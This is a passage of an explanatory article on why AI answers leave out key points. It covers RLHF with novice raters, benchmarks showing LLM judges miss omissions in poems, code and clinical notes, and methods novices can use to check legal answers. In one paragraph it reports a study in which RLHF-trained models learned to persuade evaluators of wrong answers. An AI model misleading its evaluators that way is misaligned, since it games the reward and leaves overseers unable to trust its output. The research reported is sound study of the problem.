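Readers' judgements can also affect the answers later users receive, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In a common version, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer people choose, and the AI is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

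The scores typically follow a simple formula. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The gap between the scores therefore depends on how often people choose each answer:

a − b = ln(chance of preferring A / chance of preferring B)

Suppose the florist's question has two answers. Answer A explains the notice period clearly and confidently. Answer B also says that the tenant must owe no rent, but the extra condition makes it slightly more awkward to read. If 90% of lawyers prefer B, its score will be about 2.2 (ln 9) higher than A's, and training will favour including the condition. If novices see no difference and choose at random, the scores will be equal and training will not discourage the omission. If 60% of novices prefer A because it reads better, A's score will be about 0.4 higher,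 and training will favour leaving the condition out.

These novices reward what they can see, and in this example the smoother text happens to omit the condition, so they favor an incomplete answer without wanting one. In other cases they might prefer the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The model would then learn to include more points, though not necessarily the ones that matter.

Schneiders and colleagues' experiments show how this could happen in law. If a developer had used the laypeople's ratings for training, those ratings would on average have favoured ChatGPT's way of answering over the lawyers'. Nobody would have checked whether the points that only the lawyers raised were important.

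*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports a related effect with false answers. Models trained to answer questions and write programs, using a reward that reflected human approval imperfectly, learned to persuade human evaluators even when their output was wrong. When the reward instead counted only correct answers and programs that passed every test, the models became more accurate, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, this reward gave the models no incentive to explain themselves well, so evaluators often said they were unsure about correct answers.

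Evaluators therefore approved some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones. Wen and colleagues studied wrong answers, so applying their result to omissions requires a small inference. An evaluator who can't recognise a false answer when reading it is unlikely to do better at noticing a missing point.

The experiment is now two years old, and developers now also train models with ratings by specialists and automatic tests of correctness. Law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues', which suggests that the results can please experts too. But replacing novice raters doesn't automatically solve the problem. The small model that Lee and colleagues trained on Korean judgments learned to cover fewer issues even though no novice rated its answers.

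To measure how much novices' ratings contribute to omissions, a developer would need to train one copy of a model on novices' choices and another on experts', then count the key points each leaves out. Neither Wen's nor Lee's team made that comparison.

### Users who are still learning

Relying on AI could slow a novice's progress toward expertise. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for and against this. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students solved mathematics problems better while they had access to GPT-4, but when they later worked alone, they did worse than students who had never used it.

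Etkin and colleagues found that people who were already good readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. The researchers think this happened because the summaries often left out details that a good understanding requires. These readers could have picked up those details themselves from the original.

Learners don't always notice such losses. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but scored lower on a test than those who studied in traditional ways. Melumad and Yun's participants, by contrast, felt they had learned less from AI. How much people think they are learning may depend on whether they are studying for a course or looking something up once.

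There is also considerable evidence that AI helps people learn. According to *The calculator analogy*, four large reviews published in 2025 generally found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, though one found that gains in independence were smaller and more fragile. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* reports that personalised AI learning aids raised knowledge scores by 0.53 standard deviations in 12 trials with 955 students of medicine and other health professions. That would move an average student to about the 70th percentile of the comparison group. But the trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a substantial loss to a very large gain, and the review rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

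Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in what the AI does for the learner. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a finding that students who practised with AI-generated questions got higher exam marks than those who didn't. Practice questions make students recall what they have read, while a finished answer lets them skip that work. So AI answers probably slow learning when people use them in place of their own effort, but the evidence doesn't show that every use of AI does.

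Most of these tests measured whether students knew the material they had studied. A student can do well on such a test and still be unable to judge an AI answer, if the material had the same gaps as the answer. Someone who learned about leases entirely from summaries like the florist's could describe notice periods perfectly and explain why an email is enough. But they would not notice that another summary left out the condition about rent, because the summaries they learned from left it out too.

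## Why automated checkers overlook omissions

The florist could give the judgment and the summary to a second language model and ask whether the summary leaves out anything important. The model probably has more information about leases than the florist does, but language models are much better at finding errors in a text than at finding what it lacks. A reply that nothing is missing is therefore weak evidence that the summary is complete.

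### Finding deleted lines

In the simplest version of this task, a model gets an original text and a copy with some lines deleted, and has to list the deleted lines. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models this way on poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from the software-sharing site GitHub, with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted from each. For the poems, the prompt asked which lines a student had missed when reciting from memory.

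An ordinary computer program could find the omissions perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, had an F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3 and GPT-4o scored 42.0. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

Three of the models were also tested on finding lines that the researchers had inserted. On the poems, they scored about 99.5 for insertions and between 30 and 74 for deletions. On the code, they scored at least 86.2 for insertions and between 29 and 36 for deletions. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from the Harry Potter books, and a model can spot a line from a novel in a piece of code without checking the original.

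The models generally did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is a bad sign for using them to check summaries, where a single missing point can decide the case.

### Why a gap is hard to find

Fu and colleagues think the difficulty comes from attention, the weights that a model gives to the parts of its input. A model can give a large weight to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to give weight to. The deleted line is still in the original, but it looks like every other line there, so the model has to check each line of the original for a match in the copy.

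To test this explanation, the researchers marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. Using a row of underscores instead raised scores somewhat less.

The attention explanation predicts these gains, but they don't prove it. The markers also show the model how many lines are missing and where they were, which would make the task easier for a person too. Nobody can use markers to check a real summary, because placing them requires knowing what is missing.

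### Results from newer models

Newer models are much better at finding deleted lines in ordinary text. In *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent rebuilt published tests, including AbsenceBench, from written specifications. On the rebuilt AbsenceBench, Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from May 2025, scored about 98.6 on the poems and 100 on the numbers, but only 23 to 45 on the code changes. The researchers were checking whether an agent could rebuild the tests, so this wasn't a thorough evaluation of the model. As of June 2026, the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models.

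In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models on texts that included 100 commercial contracts. They inserted stray spaces inside words, as software often does when it reads a scanned page. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku all became worse at finding deleted lines, and a moderate number of stray spaces hurt performance more than separating every letter did. The spaces had less effect on finding inserted lines. Reasoning step by step helped GPT-5.2 throughout but did not reliably help Gemini. A model may therefore find deletions in a clean copy of a lease but miss some in a poor scan.

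Today's best models can probably find almost any deleted line in clean prose. Checking a summary is harder because a summary leaves out most of its source on purpose. The checker has to decide which missing material matters, and then whether the summary gives the same information in other words. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could solve their test and still handle omissions badly.

### Clinical notes with one known error

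In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues gave LLM judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it, then measured whether the judges could tell when the note left something out.

To do this, the researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They had a model read each transcript, without any note, and list the facts that a complete note should contain. They could not use clinicians' notes as the standard because those had gaps of their own. Three further checks looked for items that were unsupported, trivial or missing, or that relied on outside information. On consultations for which people had already written such lists, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts.

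The researchers then used each list to correct the clinician's note, and made a flawed copy of this clean version with exactly one error. For example, the clean note might record that penicillin gave the patient hives, and the flawed copy would omit that fact. A panel of models checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed this check. The others often failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

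The finished set has 500 pairs of notes. The flawed copy has an omission in 298 pairs and a commission error, meaning an added or altered fact, in the other 202. The main results use 495 of the pairs.

### How well the judges did

Fox and colleagues built eight judges, one for each combination of three choices. Every judge checked whether the transcript supported everything in the note, and some also checked whether the note was complete. Each judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked each judge either once or eight times, combining the eight answers.

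Their main measure is called paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

On omissions, the best of the eight judges got about 0.63, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. It gave the flawed note a lower score in 43% of pairs and the same score in 41%, with each tie counted as half.

The table shows four of the eight judges. The last two columns give the share of notes that each judge flagged when given one note at a time, as it would be in practice.

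| Judge | Discrimination, commission errors | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, asked eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

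Across all eight judges, discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on commission errors and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The judge in the third row flagged 40.3% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged almost a third of the clean ones, so a clinician who received its warnings would soon learn to ignore them.

Even the best judge had trouble with serious omissions, scoring 0.683 on discrimination when the missing fact was critical. It scored 0.526, close to guessing, when the note still stated the fact under another heading or in other words.

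One GPT model did all this judging. When the researchers repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, discrimination was about 0.95 on commission errors, but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. The better Gemini judge flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of the clean ones. The choice of model therefore matters, but Gemini was still worse at detecting omissions than commission errors.

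The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment showed no such gap and caught between a quarter and a third of both kinds of error. LLM judges have also overrated the completeness of legal work. One marked issues as covered in answers about Korean cases when lawyers thought they were missing. Older automatic scores are no substitute, since they only partly matched how law students ranked summaries of Supreme Court opinions for completeness.

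### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

Asking the judges to check for completeness as well as support raised discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average. But it also made them more likely to flag any note, including clean ones.

Fox and colleagues also tested a judge from their own business, whose prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help. The judge then flagged 13.1% of flawed notes and 12.1% of clean ones. Replacing the line with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes flagged to 25.6%, while the share of clean notes flagged stayed the same. This was the only wording change that caught more omissions without raising more false alarms, but the judge still missed about three-quarters of the omissions, and its discrimination was only 0.556.

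Asking the judge eight times and combining its answers by vote added about 0.04. Voting partly cancels out mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next, but it can't help much when the judge overlooks the same missing fact all eight times.

The researchers then used a program to try to improve the prompts. It tested a prompt on example notes, had a model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and kept the versions that scored better. The best judge's winning prompt seemed better, but on notes the program had never used, discrimination rose by only 0.004, far less than the normal variation between runs.

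In an earlier search with the same program, the winning prompt instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The judge had no room to do this because the researchers had turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited the length of its answers to save time and money. The prompt did badly under those limits but became the best detector in the study when the judge had room to reason.

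### Checking one fact at a time

An automated checker that is asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for. Splitting that question into many specific ones fixes this. For example, the checker can answer "Does the note say that penicillin gave the patient hives?" by searching the note.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions. One is a pipeline of separate steps. First, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak items and grades the importance of the rest. A judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The other version is the prompt from the earlier search, which has one model list the facts, check them and score the note in a single answer. Any score below 10 flags the note.

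| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The single prompt catches more and costs a tenth as much. But the pipeline's flag can identify what is missing, such as a penicillin allergy, while a clinician given only a score of 9 has to reread everything to find it.

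The list accounts for only part of the benefit. In one experiment, an ordinary judge that received a list of facts but still gave a single score improved its discrimination on omissions only from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which marked each fact "present" or "absent", reached 0.786. Extra reasoning without a list raised the ordinary judge to 0.670, but it also made judges better at finding commission errors, so it did not close the gap between the two.

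Averaging the answers would have lost much of this benefit. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average, so notes with an omission still contained an average of 92.9% of the listed facts, compared with 95.3% for clean notes. On a smaller set of notes, a cut-off based on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms. A checker that reported "most points covered" for the florist's summary would likewise not show that the point that mattered was missing.

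Both versions miss most omissions, and they catch almost none when the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such omissions, the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four. These omissions probably do less harm, because a careful reader can still find the fact. The pipeline is also worse than an ordinary judge at finding commission errors, so a user would need to run both.

Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the pipeline themselves. They released their prompts, test notes and results on those notes, so others can check the work. But the pipeline resembles the method they used to build the test, which could have given it an advantage. A separately written fact-checking recipe discriminated about as well, which partly addresses that concern. A physician also sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, but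 that physician was one of the researchers.

Real notes were harder to check. The researchers ran both versions on 261 notes by the commercial AI scribes from *One note in three*. At the original settings, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those in which reviewers had verified no error. Real notes leave out many small things, so only 55.8% of the notes without a verified error scored a perfect 10, compared with at least 90% of the clean notes in the test. With a stricter cut-off, which the researchers chose using the same notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2% respectively. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those it identified the fact that reviewers had found missing.

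### What a clean check is worth

A user who gets no warning wants to know how likely it is that the note is complete. That depends on how common omissions are, as well as on the detector. Suppose that 30% of notes have an omission, a rate assumed here for the sake of the example. Of 1,000 notes, 300 have one and 700 don't. The single prompt flags 36.9% of the 300 and 6.2% of the 700:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
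|---|---|---|---|
| Has an omission | 111 | 189 | 300 |
| Has no omission | 43 | 657 | 700 |
| Total | 154 | 846 | 1,000 |

Of the 846 notes that pass, 189 have an omission, which is about 22%. In general:

chance of an omission after a pass = r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

Here r is the share of notes with an omission, d is the share of those notes that the detector flags, and f is the share of clean notes that it flags. With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.631 / (0.3 × 0.631 + 0.7 × 0.938) = 0.189/0.846, or 22%.

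So the better detector only lowers the chance of an omission from 30% to 22%. The next table shows the same calculation for other checkers, again assuming that 30% of notes have an omission.

| Checker | Chance of an omission if the note passes | Chance of an omission if the checker flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 30% | 35% |
| Pipeline | 25% | 80% |
| Single prompt | 22% | 72% |
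| Single prompt on real notes, stricter cut-off | 23% | 73% |

A pass from the best ordinary judge is almost no evidence that a note is complete, but a flag from either of Fox and colleagues' detectors is usually right and deserves attention. For a passed note to have only a 5% chance of an omission, a detector with the single prompt's false-alarm rate would have to catch about 88% of the flawed notes, well over twice as many as the single prompt catches.

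The answer depends on the assumptions. If only 10% of notes had an omission, a note that passed the single prompt would still have a 7% chance of containing one. If 30% had an omission and all the omissions were critical, that chance would be about 16%, because the prompt catches a larger share of critical omissions. Better models will improve these numbers, and some current ones may already do so. But users who don't know a checker's detection rate can't tell how much to trust its approval.

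### Learning what clinicians include

Any list of facts depends on a judgement of what is important, and models' judgements often differ from experts'. Lin and colleagues tried to learn what clinicians consider important from the summaries they write. They collected clinicians' summaries of 5,000 hospital stays, along with the full records, which contained 2.9 million sentences. They used GPT-5-mini to label whether each sentence's content appeared in the summary, then trained a much smaller model on these labels to predict which sentences in a new record a clinician would include.

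The program OmitEHR checks an AI summary by picking the 100 sentences in the record that it rates most important. A language model then looks for each sentence's content in the summary, and the program reports the sentences whose content the model can't find. Each check takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13.

The researchers tested this on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared it with a version in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence directly. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed the top ten possible omissions from each method, without knowing which method had produced them.

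| Of 250 possible omissions | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |

Clinicians' past choices were therefore a better guide to importance than GPT-5-mini's judgement. In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. If that is typical of long hospital records, the assumed rate of 30% is far too low for them, and a pass would be even less reliable.

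The clinicians disagreed about half of the 141, so many were matters of judgement. They also read a language model's short explanation beside each one, which may have influenced them. The researchers didn't mix in any sentences that the summary had covered, which would have tested whether the clinicians wrongly confirmed omissions. Most importantly, the clinicians reviewed only what the two methods had found, so the results show how often OmitEHR's warnings were right but not how many omissions it missed. Measuring that would have meant reading about 580 sentences for each stay.

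OmitEHR learns from past summaries, so if clinicians routinely leave out a fact that matters, it will tend to rate that fact as unimportant. A legal version trained on old case summaries could similarly underrate exceptions that matter to very few tenants.

### Why the repair needs a source

All these methods start from a document that contains the missing fact, and even then detection can be difficult. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changed the source to test whether a meeting summary depended on a particular fact, which someone had to choose first. Harmless rewording also affected the results. After the researchers allowed for that, the method scored only 0.59 to 0.62 at distinguishing facts the summary covered from facts it omitted, where 0.5 is chance.

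The judgment is the source for the summary of the bakery's case. A model that lists the judgment's main points one by one will probably include the condition that the tenant must owe no rent, and a search of the summary will then show that this condition is missing. Dou and colleagues' results on whole case files suggest that this method works for law, since models found much more when they went through a file item by item.

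The florist's original question, whether six months' notice by email is enough, comes without a judgment, so the checker has to list the legal issues from what it learned in training. The first model may have failed at this same task. If the checker's list leaves out rent, it will find every listed issue in the answer and report that nothing is missing.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured how much harder it is for models to write a complete list than to judge the items on one. In one test, models saw a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". F1 ranged from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest when they judged the words one at a time, but only from 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to write out all the words that fitted. Reviewing a finished list didn't solve the problem, because models noticed wrongly added items six to seven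 times as often as missing ones, or about three times as often after an adjustment for false alarms.

Most of these models were from the Qwen2.5 family, which is now old, and answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost eliminated the gap on tasks with a short, exact rule. Reasoning was less reliable when models wrote tests for computer programs, where they had to work out the requirements from a description and examples. A legal question seems closer to writing these tests, because no short rule identifies every issue that could decide whether a lease has ended. Chen and colleagues didn't test legal questions, though, and the strongest current models may do better.

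A user can sometimes supply part of the missing source. If the florist gave the checker the lease, it could find the condition about rent, but not the exception for tenants whose landlord misstated the debt, because that exception comes from judges. Statutes, judgments and lists of common issues can fill some of these gaps, and such lists helped models identify the disputed issues in Chinese cases. But someone has to choose the right documents, and a checker can't report a rule as missing if the rule appears neither in those documents nor in its own list.

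## How a novice can look for missing points

To find a missing point, the florist, like an automated checker, needs something to compare the answer with. This could be another person's list, the source text or the landlord's side of the argument. Researchers have tested some methods like these on people, but they measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, not how many missing key points novices found, so the evidence about omissions is indirect.

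### Reading someone else's list first

The simplest method is to find a list of required points and read it before reading the AI's answer. A statute may set out what a person has to prove, and a court form has a box for each fact the court requires. Lawyers also write checklists for common problems. The user turns each item into a question, then marks where the answer deals with it.

The florist could start with the lease and turn its conditions into two questions, one about notice and one about rent. If an answer discusses only notice and email, the rent question is still unanswered, which gives the florist a reason to check the account and find the £300.

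Reading the list first matters because an answer affects what its reader thinks about next, as it probably did for the business users who overlooked holidays. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that even a single bad or random answer can anchor a person's thinking. They cite a laboratory experiment on sentencing in which an arbitrary number had at least as much effect as precedent.

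There is good evidence that expert-written lists help find missing material. Models identified more of the disputed issues in Chinese cases when they had a list of common ones, and found much more in US case files when they searched for one item at a time. A list of error types also seemed to help scientists find faults they had overlooked in answers about their own papers. But models or experts used these lists, and someone had already chosen the right list for them.

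A novice needs some knowledge to find the list, such as the legal name for the problem. English lawyers use the term "break clause" for the part of a lease that lets a tenant leave early. A search for that term leads to guidance on the usual conditions, while a search for "can I give notice by email" may lead only to more about email. A novice can sensibly ask a model for the correct name, because they can check it against an official page.

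A novice can have the right text and still misread it. In October 2026, the Administrative Tribunal of Québec dismissed a case that Vincent Cormier said he had prepared with AI, according to Droit-inc's *L'avocat qui n'en était pas un* (2026). Cormier wanted the tribunal to make a municipality process his permit applications. He argued that an article of the act on administrative justice covered disputes over the use of a plot of land. The judge explained that the tribunal can hear only the environmental disputes listed in the act, which are between citizens and the environment minister. A dispute like his, she said, belonged in the Superior Court. She warned that time saved in preparation is lost if the case goes to the wrong tribunal.

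A list can also be incomplete. The florist can learn about the £300 from the lease, but not about the judges' exception, which might allow the florist to leave without paying.

### Checking a summary against facts with page numbers

When there is a source document, a user can break it into short facts and look for each one in the summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that does much of this work for lawyers. A deposition is a witness's testimony, given under oath before a trial, and the transcript often runs to hundreds of pages.

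A language model extracts the key facts from the transcript, with the page and line numbers that support each one. An LLM judge then scores each fact 2 if the summary contains all of it, 1 if it contains part of it, and 0 if it contains none of it. For a partly covered fact, the tool explains which part is missing. The user can click the reference to read the original passage, then decide whether to add anything to the summary.

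The middle score could be especially useful for legal conditions. Suppose the tool were used on the bakery judgment, and one of the facts it listed was that a tenant may leave early if they give notice and owe no rent. The florist's summary would score 1 on this fact, with a note that it omits the rent condition. A reader who had never heard of such a condition would learn of it from the note.

The tool can also compare two summaries of the same transcript. It highlights shared facts in green and facts found in only one summary in blue or yellow, and it lists the facts missing from both. A reader comparing the two summaries by eye would not see what both had left out. They may both omit many facts if the same model wrote them, since the facts a model selects as important change little between attempts.

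The tool separately checks the summary's citations. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited lines support the amount but don't specify life insurance, so the tool marks the citation as insufficient.

Farzi and colleagues demonstrated the prototype on nine public transcripts, averaging about 3,760 lines each, but did not test it with users. The design is promising, but there is no evidence that it helps lawyers find more omissions. The researchers cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text made legal experts trust summaries more and spend less time editing them. Higher trust is a benefit only if the summaries are reliable, and less editing could mean that the experts overlooked more.

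The method has two weak points. A model writes the list of facts, and in tests on clinical notes, model-run fact lists caught only a minority of omissions. The user also has to decide which missing facts matter, and a novice may not be able to pick out the one that decides the case from a hundred trivial ones, as a lawyer might. Farzi and colleagues want to let users mark facts as vital, which would help a firm whose senior lawyer did the marking but not a novice working alone.

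A novice can check an answer about a short document without the tool. The florist could number the clauses of the lease, write a sentence about each, and tick the ones that the AI's answer mentions. This takes an hour or two and requires reading the lease, which may help the florist more than the checklist does.

### Reading a random sample of what the summary left out

When a source is too long to read in full, a user can check a summary of it by reading a random sample of the passages the summary left out. Lawyers often do the same when they use software to sort documents for a lawsuit, reading a random sample of the documents marked irrelevant.

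If a share p of those passages is important, and the user reads n of them at random, then:

chance of finding no important passage = (1 − p)^n

If 9.5% of the omitted passages are important, a user who reads 30 of them at random has a 0.905^30, or about 5%, chance of finding no important ones. So a user who reads 30 and finds nothing important can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of the omitted passages are important. Dividing 3 by the number of passages read gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

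This is a weaker assurance than it may seem, because even a low share of important passages includes some. The table uses a hypothetical summary that left out 1,000 passages, only one of which decides the case.

| Passages read, with nothing important found | Upper limit on the important share | Chance that the sample included the deciding passage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
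| 300 | 1.0% | 30% |

Lawyers sorting documents mostly need to know the share, since they usually aim for a reasonable search rather than a perfect one, but the florist needs one particular point. If the summary left out 200 paragraphs of the bakery judgment and only one of them gave the rent condition, a sample of 30 would have a 15% chance of including it. If the judges repeated the condition in five of those paragraphs, the chance of finding at least one would be about 56%.

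These calculations also assume that the reader recognises every important passage. A novice could easily mistake a paragraph recording that the bakery paid its last rent the day before leaving for background. If a novice recognises only one important passage in three, the chance that a sample seems clean is (1 − p/3)^30, and the upper limit rises from 9.5% to 28.5%. If the novice recognises none, every sample seems clean, however many important passages it contains.

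A recent decision of the British Columbia Court of Appeal supports this concern. According to McMillan's *AI Has No Moral Code* (2026), the court observed that people without legal training are unlikely to have the judgement needed to assess whether a case is relevant to the issues. The company director in that appeal had represented his companies himself and relied on AI. In a narrow dispute over a $25,000 fee, he asked each opponent to admit about 200 facts. He seems to have made the opposite mistake to the florist by treating too much as important, but both mistakes come from not knowing which facts decide the case.

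A targeted search would probably be a better use of the florist's time than a random sample. Terms such as "unless", "only if", "provided that" and "except" often introduce the conditions and exceptions that summaries leave out. A user can search the source for these terms and read each sentence that contains one. The search requires no legal knowledge, but the user still has to work out whether each condition applies. The search also misses conditions that a judge states in other words.

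### Asking for the case against the answer

A user without a source document can ask the model for the best arguments on both sides. The florist might ask how the landlord would argue that the lease had not ended. A landlord's lawyer would look for unpaid rent, so the model may mention it when writing the landlord's argument, even if its original answer did not.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing arguments for and against an AI's answer helps people judge it. The participants had finished high school, and the questions came from a difficult Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Most participants could follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

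The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw some kind of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
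| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

It was lowest, at 40.9%, for people who saw arguments for and against, compared with 47.3% for people who saw only the answers. One-sided arguments made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

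The advantage of two-sided arguments is uncertain. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so a gap of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. In Palod and colleagues' results, the summary of the model's reasoning also helped people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, though by smaller amounts, even though they write that only two-sided arguments did both. On problems that participants said they didn't know how to solve, which most closely match a novice's situation, people who saw the full reasoning did slightly better (58.9%) than those who saw both sides (56.7%).

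In an earlier experiment, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) gave 192 people four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could discuss it with GPT-3.5, which on its own answered three of the four correctly. Half the participants first read an AI-written argument for each answer.

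People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who hadn't and 75% for the model alone. The arguments didn't significantly increase the gain in accuracy from talking to the model, but they did help when the model was wrong, apparently because people who had read them moved less towards its answer. However, their confidence was a slightly worse guide to whether they were right.

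The two experiments together suggest that hearing both sides makes people more sceptical, which helps when the AI is wrong and can hurt when it is right. Half the answers in Palod and colleagues' test were wrong, far more than a current model would normally give on ordinary questions. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, those who saw both sides would judge 66% of answers correctly, compared with 71% for those who saw only the arguments in favour. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time.

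The method can still be worthwhile when a mistake does much more harm than a needless check. If the florist doubts a correct answer, an hour of reading may settle the matter, but accepting an incomplete one could cost £120,000. For small everyday questions, the extra doubt may not be worth the effort.

Neither experiment tested omissions. An argument against an incomplete answer has to introduce something new, rather than point to a mistake as it can with a wrong answer. A model that knows about rent conditions may bring them up when it takes the landlord's side. One that doesn't could write a lively debate about whether email counts as notice, and the florist might think that email was the only issue.

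Nielsen and colleagues are wary of asking AI for both sides in an ordinary chat window. They worry that judges will use AI mainly for hard questions, when the judges are least certain and most easily anchored by what they read. The concern is reasonable, though they present it as a hypothesis. It would apply to novices even on easy questions, because novices are uncertain about most of the law.

Questioning the model can also help. Recchia and colleagues advised participants to ask for specific facts before asking for an overall answer, and to test each possible answer in a new conversation. They later examined 72 conversations in which people had reached the right answer even though the model's own answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people had drawn out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model had simply supported the right answer in that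 conversation.

### Following the AI's research plan

A user could instead ask the model how to check its answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. Participants received long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also received structured guidance from the same model on how to evaluate its claims.

The guidance did not help overall. People in both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

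This could happen in the florist's case. A research plan based on the answer might include checking the notice period, whether email is acceptable and how to count the six months. The florist would find support for all three points and feel reassured, even though the plan didn't cover rent.

Newer models or a different request might produce better plans. The florist could ask for common reasons why tenants fail to end a lease early, then search for cases in which tenants lost. This would focus the research on what might go wrong instead of what the answer already covers. Recchia and colleagues' result is a reason to test such plans before relying on them, but it doesn't prove that none can work.

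### Changing how software displays the text

Nielsen and colleagues argue that much of the problem lies in the chat window, which gives one finished answer and makes it hard to see what else the model might have written. They propose software that keeps the whole document on screen and emphasises the important parts, so that a reader can skim without losing anything.

A tool called GP-TSM uses a language model to separate the grammatical core of each sentence from the details. It prints the core in dark type and the details in lighter shades. If it can't separate the two with confidence, it leaves the whole passage black. In experiments with displays that highlight or shade text, some readers finished up to 30% faster, and some also understood the text better.

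This improves on a summary because the reader can still see a condition that the summary might leave out. But shading by grammar may be risky for legal text. In the sentence "The tenant may end the lease after five years if no rent is owing", the grammatical core is that the tenant may end the lease, so the rent condition might appear in pale type and a tenant reading quickly could skip it. A version for lawyers would need testing on sentences like this, and perhaps a rule that keeps every "if" and "unless" dark.

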